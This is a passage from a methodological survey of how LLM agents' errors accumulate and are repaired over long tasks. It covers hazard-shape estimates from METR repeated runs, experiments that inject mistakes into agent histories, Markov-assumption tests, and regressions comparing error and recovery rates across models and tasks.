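Repeated runs of the same task contain information that the average curve omits. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent solves a 60-minute task twice in a row with probability 0.89² = 0.79 if it is easy and 0.30² = 0.09 if it is hard. The average is 44%, the same as the success rate for a single 120-minute run. The two match because, with a constant hazard, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, whether the task is easy or hard.

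Zhao's remedy extends this to other hazard shapes. If two runs of a task are independent once the task is given, they both succeed with probability

$$p_i^2=e^{-2Z_i(t_i/s)^k}=e^{-Z_i(2^{1/k}t_i/s)^k}.$$

The right-hand side is the probability that one run succeeds on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. If the distribution of difficulties is the same at every length, averaging over tasks gives

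$$S_2(t)=S(2^{1/k}t),$$

where S₂ is the probability that two runs both succeed. On a log₂ time axis, multiplying t by 2^(1/k) means adding 1/k. The curve for two successes is therefore the single-run curve shifted to the left by 1/k:

| Hazard within a task | Shape k | Shift 1/k | One hour's double success rate equals single success at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 0.5 | 2 | 4 hours |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 2 hours |
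| Rising | 2 | 0.5 | 1 hour 25 minutes |

As k becomes very large, the shift shrinks to zero. The agent then either always or never solves a given task, so a second run adds no risk of failure.

To estimate the shift, Zhao first fits METR's curve to the single-run success rates. For a task with y successes in n runs, the share of pairs in which both runs succeed is y(y − 1)/(n(n − 1)), so six successes in eight runs give 30/56, or 0.54. Squaring the success rate would give 0.56, which is too high on average because chance variation inflates the square. Zhao then shifts the fitted curve left until it matches these pair success rates, and estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples whole families of similar tasks.

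The test of direction doesn't depend on the Weibull form. Zhao proves that if the average hazard up to time t never increases with t, the horizontal distance between the two curves is at least one everywhere. So if the other assumptions hold, a measured shift clearly below one is evidence against both a constant and a declining hazard within tasks.

### Results from METR's repeated runs

Zhao applied this to both releases. In the first, five models had a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. To reduce the chance that runs agreed only because METR had launched them together, the following estimates use pairs from different batches, with start times at least an hour apart:

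| Model (first release) | Estimated 1/k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 | 0.20–0.76 |
| o3 | 0.39 | 0.17–0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.12–0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.16–0.79 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 | 0.03–0.61 |

All five intervals lie below one. For Opus 4.5, whose horizon in this release was 132 minutes, the estimate implies that two runs of the same task at that length both succeed about 43% of the time. That figure would be 33% if the hazard were constant within each task, and 25% if all tasks of that length were equally hard.

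Zhao tried several hundred combinations of models and data subsets across both releases, and no interval for 1/k lay entirely above one. These analyses reuse the same runs, so they are far from independent. Zhao describes the result as a failure to detect a declining hazard, not as evidence that no agent has one. The result still removes the support that the average curve seemed to give Hamilton's reading.

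The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker in the second release. The table counts the models with a horizon of at least 100 minutes whose interval lies entirely below one:

| Data used | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks timed with people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| All pairs, only tasks with estimated times | not possible | 0 of 6 |

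The result for the second release depends on how METR obtained the human times. With fewer tasks, the intervals naturally widen, but the estimates move as well. Over all the models that Zhao could analyze, the median 1/k is 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for timed tasks and 0.98 for those with estimated times. (The last figure covers fewer models.)

Mixing the two kinds of task might itself lower the estimate. Most of the longest tasks have estimated times. If those tasks are harder for agents than timed tasks of the same recorded length, success falls faster with length in the combined data than in either group. This looks like a rising hazard. Zhao lists changes in the mix of tasks and errors in the human times as possible explanations but could not confirm either.

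### What the shift assumes

Independence between runs is a strong assumption. If a server problem makes eight runs fail together, their agreement makes the task look hopeless, and the estimate of 1/k is too small. Using pairs of runs from different batches avoids this unless the fault lasts for several batches. Zhao found no clear sign of extra agreement within batches, but the check was weak. In simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, it detected the correlation only 5% to 13% of the time. Overturning the result for the five models in the first release would take a correlation between 0.57 and 0.77, which seems high for runs launched separately.

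The spread of difficulty must also be the same at every task length. Eight-hour tasks can be harder per minute on average than ten-minute tasks, since k allows for that, but the relative differences in difficulty among eight-hour tasks must match those among ten-minute tasks. METR assembled its collection from three sets of tasks covering different lengths, so this condition could easily fail.

Choosing tasks by their outcomes or their number of runs can also distort the shift. The analysis includes only tasks with at least two runs. In one of Zhao's examples with a constant hazard, harder and longer tasks are more likely to have enough runs, and the estimated shift is 1.14 instead of 1. In another example, dropping the tasks that every model or no model solved moved the estimate to 1.69.

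Random errors in the human times threaten the main result less. If the recorded time is the true time plus independent noise on the log scale, the measured shift is too large, and the correct value of 1/k would be even further below one. Using METR's estimates of the noise, Zhao's correction lowered the median 1/k for the leading models from 0.39 to 0.34 in the first release and from 0.52 to 0.43 in the second. But it overcorrects if the true times are instead scattered around the recorded ones, as might happen when an expert gives several different tasks the same round number.

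The estimate also depends on METR's log-logistic curve having the right shape. Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty for AI hardly increases between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises again. Zhao tried a version without a fixed curve, but its intervals were too wide to show whether the hazard rises or falls.

Above all, a hazard within a task assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task carries the same risk as a one-hour task of the same relative difficulty. METR's data cannot test this, because each task has only one length. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found gives some reason to doubt it. Read as a survival curve, it would mean that agents almost stop failing after minute two of a task and start again after minute 30. More plausibly, METR's 30-minute tasks happen to be of a kind that agents find easy for their length.

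### A rising hazard or harder tasks

Suppose k really is above 1, say 2, and an agent completes a one-hour task 90% of the time. Doubling the length quadruples the cumulative hazard, so the agent completes a two-hour task of the same relative difficulty with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, instead of the 81% that a constant hazard predicts. The second hour may be riskier because the agent is working with the consequences of the first. Or the two-hour task may require harder work throughout, such as designing a system instead of writing one function, so that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs. Both explanations produce the same successes and failures, so repeated runs can't distinguish them.

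Even if the hazard does rise within a task, that wouldn't show that errors make further errors more likely. As the toy rates showed, a run that starts without an error becomes more likely to fail as it goes on because it may already be in error. An agent with q = b = 0.01 and no recovery has a 0.4% chance of failing within 10 steps and a 1.7% chance within 20, about four times as high. This resembles k = 2, although the risk of making an error and the risk of an error becoming fatal are both constant from step to step.

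Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on nested versions of the same task, each containing the previous one. For example, an experimenter could divide a four-hour task into four parts and check the work after each. Some runs would do all four parts, while others would start fresh at the fourth with correct work already in place. If the fresh runs fail the fourth part as often as runs that completed the first three correctly, the part itself is hard. If the fresh runs fail less often, something about doing the earlier parts raises the risk of failure.

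## Injected errors: testing whether past mistakes change the rates

Zhao's nested tasks would show whether doing the early parts of a task makes the later parts riskier. If it does, one possible reason is that the agent's mistakes are still in its context. A direct way to test this is to write mistakes into the history and see what the model does next. Most such experiments so far contradict the Markov assumption, under which repaired mistakes in the context don't affect the error rate q.

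### A running sum with planted mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and reports the running total. A turn counts as right if the model adds the correct number to its previous total, so an earlier mistake doesn't by itself make later turns count as wrong.

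All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of mistakes by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The growing length of the context or the mistakes in it might have caused this drop.

To separate the effect of past errors from that of context length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the share was zero, any decline since the first turn had to come from the length of the context. Smaller models did decline, but models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed close to perfect. As the share of injected errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in the largest models. This effect is called self-conditioning,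 in which a model becomes more likely to err because its own earlier errors are in its context. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue text plausibly, and another wrong total is a plausible continuation of a list of wrong totals.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reason at length before they answer, didn't show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the software removed earlier reasoning from the context. Gemma 3 models still showed self-conditioning when prompted to reason step by step, with their earlier reasoning left in the context.

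A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context, also helped, and Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer with shorter windows. But this task needs only the last total and the next word. A coding agent with such a short window might lose the description of what it was asked to fix.

It is harder to say how common self-conditioning is in real agent work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough and cover only failed runs, and an agent can also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it.

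### Wrong drafts and newer models

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that reasoning models are not immune. They tested 11 models on eight kinds of problem in math, science, code and puzzles. Each model solved the problems from scratch, then again with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt and an instruction to check them first. Most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on the math problems. The results for 21 problems from a 2025 math competition, HMMT, show how much the models differ:

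| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 49% | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 21% | 25% |

Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions were also structurally closer to the wrong draft than solutions written from scratch were.

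Qwen3 models reason at length in both studies, but only the wrong drafts affected them. This may be because a model can work out a running total without looking at its earlier answers, but has to read a draft to check it. If so, thinking protects an agent less when it has to reread its own work, as it usually does in coding.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports larger drops for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, of 38% on spatial reasoning problems and 40% on coding problems. In this experiment, nobody told the models that the earlier answer was wrong. In smaller models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five, so the number of past errors seems to matter as well as their presence.

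Two studies of small models suggest that the failed attempt itself, when left in the context, causes further errors. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), a model's performance fell by 6.1 percentage points when its own failed program was in the context, while a similar amount of correct code from other tasks caused no drop. The effect disappeared in a 7-billion-parameter model. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how seeing a call fail affects an agent's likelihood of repeating it. The effect was much stronger after two identical failures than after one, and slightly stronger again after three. Replacing the exact text of the call with a description of what went wrong removed almost all of the effect. Two logs with the same number of past errors can therefore carry different risks of further error, depending on how the scaffold writes those errors into the prompt.

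These experiments don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. The effect may be weaker in those models, given the small drops for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the math problems involve no tools or files.

### A lasting error is not a higher error rate

An error that persists doesn't violate the Markov assumption. In Serval (2026), *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Qwen3-8B processed a ledger and numbered each record. Without intervention, it made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then added ten to one number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and was still ten too high 20 steps later. When each later message began with the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it, usually within one step.

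Every line after the change adds one correctly, so the agent makes no new mistake. In the three-state model, such a run is in an error state with r close to zero, and a reminder raises r to nearly one. Self-conditioning, by contrast, raises the chance of a new error even after the agent has repaired the old one.

The scoring rule can blur this distinction. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, gave models chains of tool calls in which each call uses the previous result. They compared each model's accuracy given a correct history with its accuracy when building on its own calls. At a depth of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of its calls right with a correct history and 18% with its own. With the correct history, errors were about as common at later calls as at the first, so context length doesn't explain the gap.

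The benchmark compared every call with one fixed list of reference answers. After a wrong call, the model had a wrong number and could get back to the reference values only by luck, because the tools contained constants it never saw. None of the 580 wrong calls was followed by a right one. A test of whether past mistakes change the rates would find a huge effect in this log, but we would learn almost nothing about the model from it.

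Noorain and colleagues then rescored the same answers, counting a call as right if it correctly continued from the value the model held. Under this scoring, earlier errors reduced accuracy by 15% in one model and 32% in another, instead of 100%. Both intervals are wide but exclude zero. Testing for self-conditioning requires this kind of label, which turn accuracy in the running-sum experiment also provides.

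### When the error is also in the environment

In a running-sum task, a past mistake exists only in the history. In other tasks, an agent's mistake may also have changed a file or a database, and deleting it from the context doesn't undo that change. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through tasks, changed either the log or the environment, and let a model continue from there.

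In one experiment, GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 took over after an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. Adding a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised the model's accuracy on upcoming entries from 51% to 66%. When the log instead listed the correct value as the one entered, while the grid still held the wrong one, accuracy fell from 50% to 44%.

The second experiment used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Here the log said that a change to a database had succeeded or failed, and the change was either present or missing. The table shows how often the models went on to complete the task:

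| | Change missing | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Log reports success | 28% | 49% |
| Log reports failure | 45% | 38% |

Success was higher when the log was accurate in all eight models tested, and the difference met the study's stricter standard in six. The two messages differed in wording, which may explain part of the effect. Still, a single count of "errors in the context" is probably too simple for agents that act on an environment, because an agent may never go back to fix an error that its log doesn't show.

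### Why ordinary logs mislead

Most analysts have only the logs of runs that nobody interfered with. Suppose the agent makes an error at 1% of steps in 95% of runs and at half of steps in the other 5%, perhaps because the task is too hard for the agent. Within each run, errors are independent. In the pooled logs, a step is wrong 36.5% of the time after a wrong step and 2.3% of the time after a correct one. An error is therefore about 16 times as likely after an error, even though no error affects the next step.

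This happens because a run that has just made a mistake has a 72% chance of belonging to the bad 5%. The jump in TRAVERSE's terminal runs, from 5.3% to 58.1%, could have the same cause. Those two figures would result if 19% of runs made errors at 58.1% of their steps and the rest made none.

Economists studying unemployment had the same problem. People who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again, either because unemployment harms their prospects or because they had poorer prospects to begin with. In 1981, James Heckman distinguished these explanations as state dependence, where the past event changes the later risk, and heterogeneity, where people differ from the start.

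Looking further back gives a clue but doesn't settle the question. In the mixture of good and bad runs, the chance of an error depends on the last two steps as follows:

| Last two steps | Next step wrong |
|---|---|
| right, right | 1.6% |
| wrong, right | 29% |
| right, wrong | 29% |
| wrong, wrong | 50% |

The order of the two steps makes no difference, because each error is equally good evidence about the run. If the most recent step had its own effect, an error would be more likely after "right, wrong" than after "wrong, right". But order would also make no difference for a model that is affected equally by every error in its context.

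Pólya's urn, a standard example in probability, makes this exact. Let a run's chance of an error at the next step be

$$\frac{1+m}{20+n},$$

where n is the number of steps so far and m is the number of errors among them. The first step goes wrong 5% of the time. After ten steps, the chance is 13% for a run with three errors and 3% for a run with none, so errors really do lead to more errors. Yet the logs have exactly the same distribution as those from runs with fixed error rates, if the rates vary between runs according to a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19. With one run per task, no amount of data can tell the two apart.

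Repeated runs of each task can help separate the effect of past mistakes from task difficulty. If some tasks are hard, an error in one run predicts errors in other runs of the same task, even though those runs don't have the first run's mistakes in their context. If an error predicts later errors in its own run better than it predicts errors in other runs, that suggests dependence within runs. However, the difference could also come from something unrecorded that varied between runs, such as a misleading search result early in one of them. Planting errors in randomly chosen runs avoids this problem because the experimenter controls which runs contain a planted error.

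### Tests of the Markov assumption

Statisticians have several tests for memory in a log, each suited to a different kind:

| Test | What it compares | Memory it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Order test | Predictions from the last state and from the last two | Short memory |
| Number of past errors | Runs in the same state with few and many errors | Effects that build up |
| Time since the last error | Recent and distant errors | Effects that fade |
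| Time in the current state | New and old errors | Errors that become harder or easier to repair |
| Titman and Putter's tests | Runs in the same state now but different states earlier | Lasting effects of an earlier state |

Anderson and Goodman published the order test in 1957. Let n_ijk be the number of times that states i, j and k occur in a row. The test compares two estimates of the chance of moving to k, one that uses both i and j and one that uses only j:

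$$G=2\sum_{i,j,k}n_{ijk}\,\ln\frac{\hat p_{ijk}}{\hat p_{jk}}.$$

If there are two states and the next depends only on the current one, G follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds 5.99 5% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* makes the same comparison using the Akaike criterion instead of a significance threshold. In the mixture of good and bad runs, 1,000 steps would give a G of about 25 on average, so the test would usually reject the first-order chain. That rejection would be correct, because the pooled log isn't Markov, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that errors cause errors.

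The second and third tests use a regression that predicts the chance of an error at each clean step from the number of past errors and the number of steps since the last one. The step number should also be a predictor, because long runs have both more past errors and a longer context. In Serval's ledger task, the model missed repeated records or wrongly reported new ones as repeats at a rate of 0.0019 per step in the first half of the run and 0.011 in the second. Late steps required the model to remember records from much further back. A regression without the step number might attribute the increase to past errors.

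For the fourth test, the analyst estimates a separate recovery rate for each age of an error: r₁ for its first step, r₂ for its second, and so on. An error that the agent repairs at the third opportunity contributes (1 − r₁ − b₁)(1 − r₂ − b₂)r₃ to the likelihood. This is a semi-Markov model, in which the chance of leaving a state depends on how long the run has been in it. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ clearly differ, a single r is not enough. But a falling rate may only mean that the agent repairs the easy errors first, just as a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard seem to decline.

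Titman and Putter's tests don't require the analyst to specify how the past matters. Suppose 200 runs are clean at step 20, and 40 of them were in error at step 10. If five of the 200 make an error at the next step, the Markov assumption predicts that about one of the five will be among the 40. A log-rank test adds up the differences between observed and expected errors over all later steps. Titman and Putter repeat this for many choices of the earlier step and combine the results. The R package mstate includes their method. With few runs, the method will probably miss a specific effect that a well-chosen regression would find.

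Wrong labels can also affect all five tests. Suppose the judge from the hidden Markov example, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, labels an agent whose true states are exactly Markov. When the current label is "clean", the next is "in error" 7% of the time if the previous label was also "clean", but 17% of the time if it was "in error". The previous label matters because the current one may be wrong. Merging states has a similar effect, as when searches and test runs both became "tool call". Before attributing the dependence to self-conditioning, an analyst should therefore fit a hidden Markov model or check some labels by hand, and see whether splitting the states removes the dependence.

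One way to account for differences between runs is to compare steps within each run. If a run has n steps and m errors in random order, one error should immediately follow another m(m − 1)/n times on average. With 15 errors in 30 steps, that is seven. The analyst adds up the expected and observed numbers over all runs, or shuffles the steps within each run many times to see how much the total varies by chance. A run with a high error rate throughout is then no longer mistaken for evidence of memory. However, runs with a single error add no information, and a hard stretch in the middle of a task will still look like memory.

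### The Toolathlon study

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) applied a within-run comparison to about 7,000 runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use everyday and professional software. Each of 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times. Lee called a tool canonical for a task if more than half of the successful runs by other model families used it, and counted a call to any other tool as a deviation. The analysis used only cases in which a model both succeeded and failed at the same task.

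On average, 18.1% of calls were deviations. After a deviation, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be one too (95% interval 20.2 to 25.2). The regression gave every run its own baseline, so runs that deviate more throughout can't explain the increase. If deviations came in random order, this method would give about −4 points for runs of this length, because each deviation leaves fewer for the remaining calls.

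The result is good evidence that deviations cluster within runs, but weaker evidence about errors, because an unusual tool can be a good choice. An agent that opens a spreadsheet with an unusual tool will probably use it again for the next sheet, and Lee's method would count both calls as deviations. Some stages of a task may also need unusual tools more often than others. The increase was 24.7 points in failed runs and 20.7 in successful ones, so most of this clustering occurs whether or not the run fails.

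Wang and colleagues think the study can support a causal claim because it holds the model and the task fixed. That seems insufficient for interpreting the 22.7 points causally. Which runs go well may be random, but deviations aren't randomly assigned to particular calls, and whatever led to the first deviation may still be present at the next call.

In an older result, SWE-agent with GPT-4 eventually made a successful edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard edits are more likely to fail both the first time and again, so this gap could exist even if the failed attempt had no effect.

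### When an earlier recovery seems to help

An agent can also learn from a past error. *When to Intervene?* looks for this in ReInBench by pairing each repaired error with every later error in the same run. Of the 613 pairs, 200 contain two errors of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice. The agent repaired the later error in 76.0% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% of the 413 pairs with different types. The paper suggests that agents reuse what worked the first time.

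Differences between types of error could produce the same gap. Suppose that agents repair errors of half the types 84% of the time and errors of the other half 11% of the time, regardless of what happened earlier. A repaired error is probably of an easy type, and so is a later error of the same type. After repairing one error, agents would therefore repair a later error of the same type 76% of the time, and a later error of an unrelated type about 47.5% of the time.

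Recovery times also give some support for learning. When the agent repaired both errors in a same-type pair, the second repair took no longer than the first in 79.4% of cases, compared with 52.5% for different types. Ties count as "no longer", and errors of the same type probably take similar times to repair, so the same-type figure would be above 50% even without learning. The pairs also overlap, since a run with five errors, each repaired before the next begins, contributes ten pairs.

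Every pair begins with a repaired error, so the data don't show what happens after an unrepaired one. To isolate the effect of experience, an experimenter could stop runs just before a second error of a known type, copy them, remove the record of the first repair from some of the copies, and compare the recovery rates. The environment would have to be in the same state in both sets of copies.

### Adding history to the state

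If past errors change the transition rates, an analyst can keep the Markov model by including the number of past errors in the state. The clean state might be split into three, with zero, one, and two or more past errors in the context. Each of these states can then have its own transition rates.

The cost is that the same data have to support more rates. Here is an invented set of 200 runs of up to 30 steps:

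| Past errors in context | Clean steps | New errors | Estimated q | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500 | 90 | 0.020 | ±0.004 |
| One | 700 | 28 | 0.040 | ±0.015 |
| Two or more | 200 | 16 | 0.080 | ±0.038 |
| All clean steps | 5,400 | 134 | 0.025 | ±0.004 |

The margins treat steps as independent, so the true margins are probably wider. The single estimate of 0.025 is precise but wrong for runs that have already had trouble. The estimate for those runs matters most on long tasks, but it rests on only 16 errors. Splitting r and b in the same way, and adding three age groups for errors, would leave some rates with almost no data.

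A regression needs fewer parameters:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\alpha+\beta m+u.$$

Here m is the number of past errors in the context, and u is the frailty, an unrecorded difference between tasks or runs. In the table, the odds of another error roughly double with each past error, which corresponds to a β of about 0.7 if u is left out. If u is included, hard tasks can account for some of the increase. Unlike Heckman's employment data, agent logs start at the first step, so nobody has to guess what happened earlier. Still, with one run per task, the split between β and u depends heavily on the assumed shape of u, as Pólya's urn shows. Running each task several times, with the same u for all its runs, makes the split much more reliable.

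The best definition of m depends on the scaffold. If old turns drop out of the context, m should decrease when a turn containing an error drops out. If the scaffold replaces failed calls with descriptions, those calls may hardly count toward m. For agents that change files or databases, the results of Pakhomov and colleagues suggest recording separately whether the environment still contains the error and whether the log describes it correctly.

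A developer who wants to reduce errors needs to know whether self-conditioning or hard tasks cause the increase in q. Removing repaired mistakes from the context would bring q back to about 0.02 if the cause is self-conditioning, but would have no effect if the cause is hard tasks. The distinction matters little for predicting more runs of the same kind, because the table gives the right rates in either case.

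## Premature reward claims: regression across models and conditions

A developer choosing between agents can use regression to estimate whether the model, the prompt or the scaffold changes the transition rates, provided the runs differ only in ways that the regression includes. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* comes close to meeting this requirement because the experimenters set the conditions themselves, but it covers only one kind of event.

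### Waiting for the larger reward

The experiment adapts the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or a larger reward for waiting. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a reward of 1 and end the run, or wait. An agent that waited through all 20 steps received 2. Each of the eight models ran under 64 conditions, which combined four factors: whether agents saw each other's choices, whether they had to question themselves before deciding, the age of the character they played, and how much that character craved the treat.

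Agents claimed the reward early in 14,025 of 84,540 runs, or 16.6%. The paper gives 17.6%, which is probably an average over the 512 combinations of model and condition. About 6.2% of runs ended with a claim at the first step. After that, the hazard of a claim averaged about 0.7% per step.

The paper treats runs that reach step 20 as censored, although waiting that long is a success. This doesn't affect the estimated hazards, because no claim was possible afterwards. Because every run has the same limit, the Kaplan–Meier curve is the share of agents still waiting at each step.

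For the regression, each run contributes one row of data per step. A run with a claim at step 3 contributes two zeros and a one, and a run without a claim contributes 20 zeros. The model for the hazard h at step t is

$$\ln\frac{h_t}{1-h_t}=\alpha_t+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots$$

Each step has its own α, so the hazard can rise and fall over the run. The x's indicate the condition and the model. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which that condition multiplies the odds of a claim at every step. The last two columns below apply each ratio to an invented agent with a hazard of 0.5% at every step, which would claim early in 9.5% of its runs:

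| Comparison | Odds ratio | New hazard per step | Runs with an early claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child instead of adult | 8.65 | 4.2% | 57% |
| Senior instead of adult | 5.60 | 2.7% | 43% |
| No stated desire instead of craving | 0.24 | 0.12% | 2.4% |
| Self-questioning required, not optional | 1.10 | 0.55% | 10.4% |
| Choices private, not shared | 0.99 | 0.50% | 9.4% |

An odds ratio is close to the ratio of hazards only when the hazards are small. If the hazard were 20%, an odds ratio of 8.65 would raise it to 68%, which is 3.4 times as high.

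Since every model ran under every condition, differences between models can't explain these effects. But a claim may not be an error. The rules allowed agents to claim at any time, and an agent playing a child who craves marshmallows may simply be playing the part well. When the experimenters removed the personas, nearly all agents waited to the end.

The regression also includes the model as a predictor, but the paper doesn't report those coefficients. The differences between models must be large, because of the 13,780 claims whose stated reasons the team could classify, GPT-4o-mini made 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 4,545. One coefficient per model is also too simple, because it moves the whole hazard curve up or down on the log-odds scale but can't change when the peaks occur. Gemini's hazard was concentrated in the first few steps, while the hazards for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small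 rose again between steps 14 and 19. To capture these differences in timing, the regression would need separate step effects for each model.

### A regression for each transition

With three states, an analyst can give each transition its own coefficients. If z describes the agent or the condition, the per-step probabilities are

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\alpha_q+\beta_q z,\qquad \ln\frac{r}{1-r-b}=\alpha_r+\beta_r z,\qquad \ln\frac{b}{1-r-b}=\alpha_b+\beta_b z.$$

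The last two equations form a multinomial logit, which handles several possible outcomes at once and keeps their total probability from exceeding one. In continuous time, the analyst instead multiplies each transition intensity by exp(βz), which the msm software can do. Nobody seems to have published such a regression for agents' errors and recoveries.

The next table shows why separate coefficients matter. The two agents are invented, and each ran 100 times on the same tasks:

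| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 80 | 80 |
| Errors / clean steps | 80 / 2,000 | 40 / 2,000 |
| Recoveries / steps in error | 60 / 200 | 20 / 200 |
| Failures / steps in error | 20 / 200 | 20 / 200 |
| q | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| r | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| b | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A regression on success would show no difference between agents C and D, but C makes errors twice as often as D and recovers three times as fast. Setting z to 1 for agent C and 0 for agent D gives β_q = 0.71 and β_r = 1.39. A developer should therefore work on preventing errors in agent C and on repairing them in agent D.

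The coefficient for failure, β_b, is 0.29, even though both agents have the same b. The multinomial logit compares failing with staying in error, and agent C stays in error less often because it recovers more often. It is best to convert the coefficients back into probabilities to avoid misreading them.

### Recovery by model in ReInBench

ReInBench contains the errors of three models on the same set of OSWorld tasks. *When to Intervene?* compares their recoveries on all tasks, then only on the shared tasks where all three models made errors:

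| Model | Errors | Errors per run | Recovered, all tasks | Recovered, shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 588 | 1.9 | 45.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 343 | 1.0 | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 271 | 0.8 | 60.9% | 52.7% |

The recovery share falls for all three models, probably because tasks on which every model errs are harder than average. It falls most for Kimi, whose overall figure also includes errors on tasks that at least one other model completed without any. Kimi must have recovered from a larger share of those errors. For example, if half of its errors were on the shared tasks, it recovered from about 69% of the others. Sonnet 4.5's lead over Kimi grows from 5 points to nearly 12, while its lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changes.

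Comparing shared tasks is fairer, but the models may still have made different errors on them. An agent that avoids the easy mistakes is left with the hard ones, which can make it look worse at recovery. Here is an invented example:

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered from easy errors | 90 of 100 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Recovered from hard errors | 30 of 100 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
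| Recovered from all errors | 120 of 200 (60%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

The stronger agent makes fewer errors of each kind and is better at repairing both, yet it recovers from a smaller share of its errors overall. Comparing the agents only on tasks where both erred might not help, because one may have made the easy error and the other the hard one. Adding error type to the regression would solve the problem here, but with real logs it works only if the types reflect how hard the errors are to repair.

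A better solution is to give every agent the same error. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, used a similar design to test a recovery aid. An agent built on Qwen3-14B did household tasks in a text-based simulator. A quarter of the way through a run, the software showed it an outdated observation. The team then continued the run twice from the same state, once with a fresh observation of the environment and once without.

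The pairs show how often refreshing turned a failure into a success and how often it turned a success into a failure. The average effect is the difference between these two rates. A rule for when to refresh raised the number of successes from 211 to 220 in 300 test episodes.

To compare models, an experimenter could give each one the same faulty state and measure r directly. But a model may treat a history written by another model differently from its own, and the result applies only to the planted errors. To estimate how often an agent would recover in its own runs, the experimenter would have to weight the recovery rates by how often that agent makes each kind of error.

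### Task effects and repeated runs

Tasks differ so much that comparisons of agents have to account for the task. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three models under three scaffolds, the task explained 32% of the variance in success across 642 coding tasks. The model explained 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. These shares depend on which models are compared, and models of similar ability will explain little of the variance.

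An analyst could give each task its own coefficient, but ReInBench has 358 OSWorld tasks and only 1,202 errors on them. A random effect needs far fewer parameters. In the equation for recovery, for example, the right-hand side becomes

$$\alpha_{\text{agent}}+v_{\text{task}},$$

where the v's come from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the data determine only how widely they spread. The equation for q gets its own task effect, u. The two effects can be correlated, since a task that causes many errors may also make them hard to repair.

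Random effects let the analyst keep tasks that only some agents attempted. But they assume that a task's difficulty is unrelated to which agents attempted it. If one agent ran only easy tasks and another only hard ones, the regression would attribute the difference in difficulty to the agents.

Two agents may also be good at different tasks, but with one run per agent and task, this is hard to distinguish from luck. For example, *When to Intervene?* looks at the shared tasks on which at least one of three models recovered from all its errors. All three did so on 7.8% of these tasks, and only one did on 52.9%. These figures don't show that the models have different strengths, because they would be about 8% and 55% if each model independently had a 40% chance of recovering from all its errors on every task.

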